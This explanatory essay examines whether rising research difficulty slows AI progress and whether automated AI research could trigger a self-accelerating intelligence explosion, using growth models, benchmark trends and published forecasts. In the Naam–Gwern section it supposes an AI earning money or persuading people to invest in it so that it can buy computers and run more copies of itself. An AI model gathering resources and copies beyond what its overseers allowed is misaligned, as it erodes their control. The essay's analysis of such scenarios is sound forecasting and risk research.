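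Language models are now the main evidence on this point. Their designers choose a network's structure, collect text and set a training goal, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes rules for translating a sentence or finding a fault in a program. The networks are distantly connected to neuroscience through the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. Quanta Magazine's *AI is nothing like a brain, and that's OK* (2025) reports that the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish". If he is right, researchers built useful systems on a mistaken account of the brain.

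Similarly, steam engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. A current language model can state that a tightrope walker has good balance, write programs, translate, and play games with varying skill. It also solves problems that Allen and Greaves would surely have counted as requiring intelligence. Their second premise now looks false as a claim about what people must know before they can build a broadly capable system.

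The 2011 article treated understanding the brain as a precondition, but a weaker claim may survive, that it would help models learn from less text. Current models need far more text than a child does, and some researchers think that only a better understanding of the brain will close the gap. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes a project, to which Bezos contributed $50 million, where AI researchers and neuroscientists search for this algorithm side by side. One of its founders says a baby learns English from a couple of hundred thousand utterances.

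The article's conclusion about dates could still be right even if its premise is wrong. Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, still gives a date of about 2045, which is 19 years away. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) defines the singularity by two features, machine intelligence above the human level and repeated self-improvement, and argues that the systems of July 2026 had neither. People disagree about that assessment, but even if it was correct, we can infer little from it about the next two decades.

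Language models also provide evidence for both sides. The program that trains a model is tiny compared with the model it produces, which fits Kurzweil's view that a compact design plus learning can create a very complicated mind. But researchers who study how a trained model works face much the same difficulty as neuroscientists. The brake may therefore still apply when the goal is understanding, as when agents try to explain a disease or another model's behaviour. When people only want something that works, they can sometimes get it through trial, measurement and more computing power.

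The remaining, broader claim is that improvements of any kind get harder as a field advances. It doesn't depend on the brain, and economists have tried to measure it.

### Ideas that cost more to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth of an industry's output by the research effort behind it:

Research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

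"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries aren't counted as more research effort. If growth stays at 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, a finding covered in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). The table gives the corresponding rates for crops and medicine.

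| Field and period | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistor density | −6.8% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −9.9% |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −7.3% |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −6.1% |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | −3.4% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | New active substances approved in the US | −3.5% |
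| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | −5.7% |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved, per publication | −0.6% |

The crop figures count research aimed directly at better seeds. With a broader count that includes crop protection, the declines are smaller, and research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year. The two rows for cancer also differ greatly because they count research differently. The decline is fairly consistent, but its rate is uncertain. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Nintil mentions a later study by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

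Chip density doubled about 21 times in 43 years. If the effort needed for a doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Chips improved so fast that even a modest increase in difficulty per step added up to a large one per year. A field with a weak complexity brake can therefore still need rapidly growing numbers of researchers.

One objection critics raise is that the measure treats progress as percentage growth. If farmers gain the same number of bushels per acre every year, the percentage falls, and so does measured research productivity, even with a constant number of researchers. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity in the whole economy has grown by roughly constant amounts. For chips, the choice of unit reverses the result. The last doubling added more transistors per chip than all the earlier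 ones combined, so each researcher's output rose enormously when measured in transistors added.

Duplicated work is a more serious problem when the question is about adding agents. Dividing progress by the number of researchers assumes that twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress if ideas were no harder to find. If progress instead grows with the square root of their number, because they partly repeat each other's work, 18 times as many researchers would make only 4.2 times as much progress. Difficulty would then have risen 4.2-fold rather than 18-fold, and crowding would explain the rest of the decline in progress per researcher. The data on chips alone can't separate crowding from rising difficulty.

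Research spending also pays for things that the chosen measure leaves out. Chip makers work on power use as well as density, and drug companies spend heavily on trials that make new medicines safer without increasing their number. Old fields may decline while new ones open up. Counting improvements to steam locomotives, for example, would have revealed little about progress in transport after 1920. Bloom and colleagues answered this objection with data on individual firms and the whole economy, where research productivity also fell. But those data measure ideas only indirectly, through sales, employment and economy-wide productivity.

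None of this shows that Allen and Greaves's mechanism was at work, because the numbers would also fall if easy discoveries ran out, training took longer or regulation became stricter. Still, effort has risen so much in so many fields that it is hard to believe that discoveries generally get easier.

### Minds that design better minds

Naam applied the idea of rising difficulty to AI in two 2014 blog posts. He is sure that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, as he told Gizmodo for *Is it time to give up on the Singularity?*, but thinks they are much harder to build than enthusiasts believe. His example was computational chemistry, where simulation time grows at least with the square of the number of particles. If designing a mind is like this, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only one 70% as intelligent as itself.

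The 70% figure comes from a square root. If the difficulty of the problem grows with the square, an AI with twice the original team's ability gets √2, or about 1.41, times as far as the team did, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2. The calculation is flawed because it assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a mind of 1, when the same team has just designed a mind of 2. Gwern notes that the result is also absurd because the AI could simply copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent.

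Naam's second post used a better model, which a reader, Paul Baumbart, had put into a spreadsheet. In a simple version of the idea, a mind at level n does n units of design work per month, and the total work needed to reach each level follows one of four rules.

| Total work to reach level n | Months from level 1 to 2 | From 2 to 3 | From 4 to 5 | From 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
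| n² | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| n³ | 7 | 9.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 2ⁿ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 57 |

With the first rule, each step takes less time than the last and growth is exponential. With the square rule, every step takes about two months. With the cube or exponential rule, each step eventually takes longer than the one before. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway, and in this model he is right. But none of the rules imposes a ceiling, since even with exponential difficulty the next level is always reached, though it soon takes years.

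Gwern's main answer is that Naam's model holds the AI's computing resources fixed, whereas an AI that can earn money or persuade people to invest in it could buy more computers. It could also run many copies of itself. Diminishing returns then mean that each level takes more resources, but this doesn't by itself limit how many levels the AI can reach.

Gwern also argues that small gains in ability can have large effects. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. That difference implies that Komodo would score 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Animals provide a rougher example. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but isn't 284 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Returns to extra neurons probably diminished throughout, but humans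 still changed the planet in a way that cats did not.

These are good replies to the claim that rising difficulty makes powerful AI impossible or unimportant, but weaker replies to claims about the speed of progress. Buying computers takes time and money, factories take years to build, and extra copies of one model add less if they repeat each other's work. The outcome depends on whether resources can grow faster than difficulty rises, and Gwern doesn't estimate either rate.

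### Steady progress from fast-growing inputs

Recent AI progress is one possible test of the complexity brake, because both the results and the resources are on record. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress was slower before 2024, so whatever brake exists hasn't yet caused a visible slowdown.

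The inputs have grown much faster than the index. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. If training compute had kept growing 4.5-fold a year while the index rose 14 points a year, each point would have taken about 11% more compute than the one before. Better algorithms, better data and larger staffs also contributed, so the 11% doesn't measure how much harder each point became.

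Suppose that inputs quadruple every year and the index rises at a constant rate. The brake could be strong, with AI research getting several times harder every year and companies increasing their spending even faster. It could also be weak, with research getting only slightly harder and most of the extra spending adding little. The steady rise in the index fits both explanations.

| | Strong brake, outspent | Weak brake, low returns to inputs |
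|---|---|---|
| Effect of four times the inputs on the pace | 4 times as fast | 1.15 times as fast |
| Increase in difficulty per year | 4-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Pace after one year without growth in inputs | 25% of the old pace | 87% |
| Pace after three years without growth in inputs | 1.6% | 66% |

In both columns, the two effects cancel as long as inputs keep quadrupling. The weak-brake column assumes the pace grows with the 0.1 power of inputs. Growth models express the rise in difficulty as an exponent, and we can't infer that exponent from a steady trend without already knowing how much extra inputs help.

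The problem is worse because the index has no natural unit, so going from 150 to 160 may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 130 to 140. If the later points represent larger gains in useful ability, a constant 14 points a year is an acceleration, and the brake is weaker than it looks. If companies have learned to train their models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, the later points could represent smaller gains, and the brake could be stronger than it looks.

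The best way to separate the explanations would be to observe a period in which research continued but its inputs stopped growing. The companies' inputs have kept growing so far, but they can't do so indefinitely. If capital spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030. Once growth in spending slows, a strong brake would show up within a year or two, unless AI systems were by then doing enough of the research themselves.

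## Parallel researchers and the dispute over self-accelerating AI research

In the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied, companies that wanted more researchers, such as plant breeders at a seed company, had to hire them. AI research may become an exception. If AI systems can do all of the research, better software lets the same chips run more of them, so each advance increases the number of AI systems working on the next. Progress could then speed up without more spending, or it could slow down because the extra systems add too little and the work gets harder too fast.

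### Two exponents

Most forecasts of this feedback use a growth model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of a technology, such as how much an AI system can do with a given number of chips, and let L be the number of researchers. The pace of progress, meaning the percentage by which A rises in a year, is:

Growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. A lower value can come from steps that must be done in order, coordination or duplicated work, and the model has no separate terms for these causes. The difficulty exponent, β, represents the complexity brake in its broad form. At β = 1, the pace halves each time A doubles if the number of researchers stays the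 same.

The table shows how the pace changes when researchers are added and A stays the same.

| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 4 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 2 times as many |
| 1.40 | 2.6 times | about 630 times | 1.6 times as many |

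The last row uses the value in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Naam objects to their assumption that doubling the labour multiplies the pace by about 2.6. Their paper doesn't state that number, but it follows from λ = 1.40, since 2^1.40 is 2.64. (Starting from the rounded 2.6 gives about 570 for the third column instead of 630.)

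However small λ is, enough researchers can produce any pace, so this model has no counterpart to the ceiling in Amdahl's Law.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives:

Growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ − β)

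If λ is greater than β, the pace rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. So progress can accelerate even if research keeps getting harder and researchers partly repeat each other's work, as long as λ exceeds β.

### Why past growth reveals only a ratio

When a technology has grown at a steady rate, the extra researchers must have just made up for the rising difficulty. If A grows at a rate g_A and the number of researchers at g_L, then λ × g_L = β × g_A, and therefore:

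λ/β = g_A/g_L

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general version of this result. The ratio λ/β is often written r, for returns to research effort, and the condition for acceleration becomes r > 1. Two growth rates are enough to determine whether a field's r exceeds 1. But as with the steady rise of Epoch's Capabilities Index, the same history fits either a high λ with a high β or a low λ with a low β, and these combinations have very different consequences.

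| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.30, β = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Pace with 100 times the researchers | 630 times | 4 times |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 94% |
| Time until the pace has risen tenfold | 1.4 years | 6 years |
| Improvement in A by then | 370-fold | 800 billion-fold |

The left column uses Chan and colleagues' values, and both columns assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the right column, progress also accelerates as long as the exponents hold, but software would have to improve 800 billion-fold before the pace rose tenfold. Software would probably reach physical limits long before that. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion unless λ is also fairly large.

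The ratio also has to hold for AI systems. The data come from human researchers, whose numbers grew at most a few-fold in a year. A forecast based on these data assumes that copies of a model interfere with each other's work no more than people do, and that λ stays the same when the workforce becomes a thousand times larger.

### The case for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from software alone, with no new chips. In their toy model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles the number of researchers the chips can run.

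| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if progress fades | Months | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed, so simple extrapolation gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Forethought expects physical limits to end the process well before that, but sees no reason why those limits should lie just above the capability of the first system that can automate AI research.

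In the toy model, λ is 1 because twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. If their output grew only with the square root of their number, the second doubling in the accelerating case would take 2.1 months and the third 2.25, so progress would slow. This problem affects Forethought's forecast less than the toy model, because the forecast uses historical values of r, which already include any crowding among human researchers.

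For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Forethought raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements missing from the data, such as better tools for finished models. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing. Both adjustments are judgments, and the final range includes values above and below 1.

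Software progress could be fast for a while even if it keeps slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two works don't offer independent support. The later paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher costs no more to run than today's systems.

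Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r, the returns to research, from Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. If the average values of λ and β held and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

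The λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of duplicated effort, because it implies that each researcher achieves more as the field gets more crowded. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r too high. The estimate of λ is also less certain than the ratio, because λ can't be determined from steady growth alone.

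At very large numbers, this λ leads to absurd results. Going from thousands of researchers to millions would multiply the pace by almost 16,000, and software that now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months would do so every 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues don't predict this. Their timetable starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in the workforce, and they caution that the model may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. But the jump is a main reason to expect automation to matter, so a forecast needs some account of λ at that scale.

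### Better software and more researchers

The claim that better software yields more AI researchers is also an assumption. If every improvement reduced the computing power needed to run a model, doubling efficiency would allow twice as many copies. But some improvements make a model more capable without reducing the computing power it needs to run, so the number of copies stays the same. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to efficiency, though they call this potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r are based on the computing power needed to train a model, so they mostly concern this second kind of progress.

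*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour. In its model, if AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and can't sustain exponential growth. The model also includes tasks that only humans can do, and growth slows if the share of these tasks shrinks too slowly.

However, counting researchers may undervalue ability. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, a more capable model could add more to research than the proportional assumption implies, while running millions more copies of a mediocre model would add less.

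### Experiments and training runs

Automated AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a hundred times as many automated researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

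Forethought expects several ways around this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. With so much cheap labour available, AI systems could check every experiment for faults before starting it and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

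These workarounds depend on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a reliable test of a new method needs 1% of the effective computing power of the largest training run. If software becomes twice as efficient, the old test needs half as much computing, but the effective computing power of the largest run also doubles, so the test must double in size too. The number of useful experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available are evidence against a software-only explosion in this case. If small tests of a fixed size are enough, the number of experiments doubles along with efficiency.

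The GPT-4 predictions show that small runs can reveal a lot about large ones. But the transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains at high computing power and only small gains at low power, so small tests would have undervalued it. Forethought also suggests that each increase in computing power may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries that work only at that scale. If so, these discoveries would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

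Experiments also take time because training is a long series of steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Trammell calls this serial depth. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each one takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

The longest experiments are the training runs for new models, which can take three months or more. If developing a new generation takes nine months of research followed by three months of training, unlimited researchers could cut the total from twelve months to three, a fourfold speedup. This is an application of Amdahl's Law in which the training run is the serial part.

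Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can cut the run to a third of its length and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. Suppose the first run takes three months and each later run takes two thirds as long as the one before. Together the runs would take no more than nine months, however many generations there are, so they would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

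But gains used for speed can't also be used to improve the next model. If r is only slightly above 1, this could bring the feedback below the threshold, and Forethought accepts that the time needed for training might stop acceleration. Developers can avoid some long runs by improving an existing model after its main training, but neither Forethought nor Chan and colleagues know how much developers can gain this way.

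### A ceiling on usable researchers

Trammell rejects the assumption that a power law in the number of researchers holds without limit. He asks readers to imagine trying to raise the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory became more productive. A good enough simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the line much faster. The limit can therefore change, but it is finite at any given time.

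He therefore adds a second input, which he names parallelization technology. It includes everything that helps researchers divide work, carry it out side by side and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Usable research effort is the scarcer of the two:

Usable effort = the smaller of (available research effort, effort that parallelization technology can absorb)

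Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as available effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, only more slowly. If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continuous acceleration.

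Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β can illustrate these cases. When software doubles in efficiency, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The table shows what happens if the number that can usefully work together less than doubles.

| Growth in usable researchers with each doubling of software efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 76% |
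| 80% | 88% |
| 65% | 100% |
| 50% | 114% |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In the last row, progress fades although the historical ratio is well above 1. We can't tell from that ratio which row applies if, as Trammell believes, human research rarely reached the ceiling. He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, and we can learn little from data from such a period about what happens when researchers are abundant.

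Researchers cannot add enough chips to run every experiment at once and keep the best result, so they have to choose which to run, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trammell illustrates the problem with models that have 10 trillion parameters of one bit each. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion such models, and storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

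Trammell still considers a technological explosion probable. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others, without years of training. He expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together. After that, raising that number further is itself a research problem.

He identifies a gap in the usual forecasts but doesn't show where the limit is. Cursor's redesign of its swarm suggests coordination can improve quickly, but it doesn't show that the number of useful agents could keep up with a workforce that doubles every few months.

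### The present strength of the feedback

AI systems don't yet do all of AI research, so the equation with L in proportion to A describes a possible future. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or staff. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1.

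The first quantity is r, the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also grew about threefold, so they set r at 1. Growth then accelerates only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. The second is how much efficiency raises AI capability. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The third is how much each point raises the productivity of AI research. About 15% per point would be enough, because 4.5 such increases compound to roughly a doubling.

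Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which makes the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be. They call this a rough calculation from reported productivity gains and say the figure has been rising. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated a much wider gap, with the loop needing to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

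The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so the loop would already be strong enough. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't tell from these data whether the loop is above or below the threshold, but the calculation shows which measurements would help.

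A METR report on Anthropic doesn't necessarily contradict them, even though METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress ("perhaps ≈80%", as quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). AI can speed up research while chips and staff are also growing, and the speedup may stop when they stop growing. The estimate also relies on data that outsiders can't check. The same article reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That means β is positive, which nearly everyone in the dispute accepts, but it doesn't settle whether β is larger than λ.

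Acceleration may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, perfecting the first would at most double the system's efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's Law, with computing power in place of time. Progress would speed up while AI improved the first process, then stall until AI could improve the second.

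### From test scores to the pace of research

Naam goes further in his October essay. He accepts that many agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that adding agents does little to help a team solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from larger teams look logarithmic or weaker. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

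If the pace of research grew only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, acceleration would not last for any positive β. For example, if β is 0.2 and each tenfold increase in AI researchers adds an amount equal to one researcher's pace to the overall pace, the pace rises at first as software improves. It is back where it started after a thousandfold improvement and has fallen to 44% of its original value after a millionfold improvement.

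The argument is weakest where it moves from test scores to the pace of research. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, and its score is the share a team can answer. If one agent solves 50% and a team of a hundred solves 55%, the other 99 agents add only five percentage points. But if each agent tests a different idea for making training cheaper, a hundred agents can test a hundred ideas in the time one agent tests one. The growth model is about that kind of output, and Naam's concession that swarms are useful for speed applies to much of it.

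The shape of a score curve also depends on the unit. Epoch's index rises by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute, which is logarithmic growth. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index, which turns the same data into a steep power law. The choice of measure doesn't change their result, because they also need to know how much each gain in capability adds to research. Naam's curves for teams need a similar conversion before anyone can read λ from them.

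His conclusion depends on what AI progress requires. If progress needs conceptual breakthroughs that no single copy could make, many copies may fail together, and benchmark results on hard questions are relevant. If it comes mostly from many moderate improvements, speed matters more. The writer Dwarkesh Patel takes the second view and compares AI research to the kind of mathematics where AI systems have found many overlooked results through persistence.

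Test scores could also overstate how well swarms would do research. Benchmark questions have known answers, but researchers have to find out which of their ideas work, often through slow experiments. Naam found a low ratio of experiments to tokens in OpenAI's data, which fits his view, although that ratio has its own problems.

A better argument for a low λ among AI researchers comes from small experiments with copies of one model, which have found effective team sizes of only one or two. If λ is lower for copies than it was for people, while β stays the same, the historical ratio makes acceleration look more likely than it is. Trammell, however, expects that teams of AI researchers could eventually become more diverse than human ones. Developers can retrain a neural network much more freely than a brain, so they could deliberately produce AI researchers with different knowledge and habits.

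AI systems can also speed up research without running more copies. Suppose one round of research takes six days of thinking and four days of running an experiment. Thinking ten times as fast shortens the round from 10 days to 4.6, and even instant thinking couldn't bring it below four. Choosing better experiments can save more, because it also reduces the time spent running them. If a researcher with better judgment needs half as many rounds, the whole project takes half as long. Trammell lists this improvement in "research taste" among the ways automation could accelerate progress regardless of any limit on parallel work.

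### Measuring λ directly

Trammell's proposed NanoGPT experiment would measure output in research instead of answers to questions. If agent populations of different sizes each work towards the same improvement, λ can be estimated from how long they take. Ten times as many agents would need a tenth of the time at λ = 1, about a third at 0.5 and half at 0.3. If adding agents stopped reducing the time beyond some number, that would be evidence for Trammell's ceiling. He also suggests tracking how that number changes as developers invest in better coordination tools, which would measure the growth of parallelization technology.

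The result would depend on how much computing each population gets for experiments. If computing grows in proportion to population, the test measures what happens when a company adds researchers and chips together. A software-only explosion would have to happen on a fixed supply of chips. To test that case, every population should get the same total amount of computing, and the measured λ would probably be lower. The test would also understate the delays that come from training large models, because NanoGPT is small and its training runs are short.
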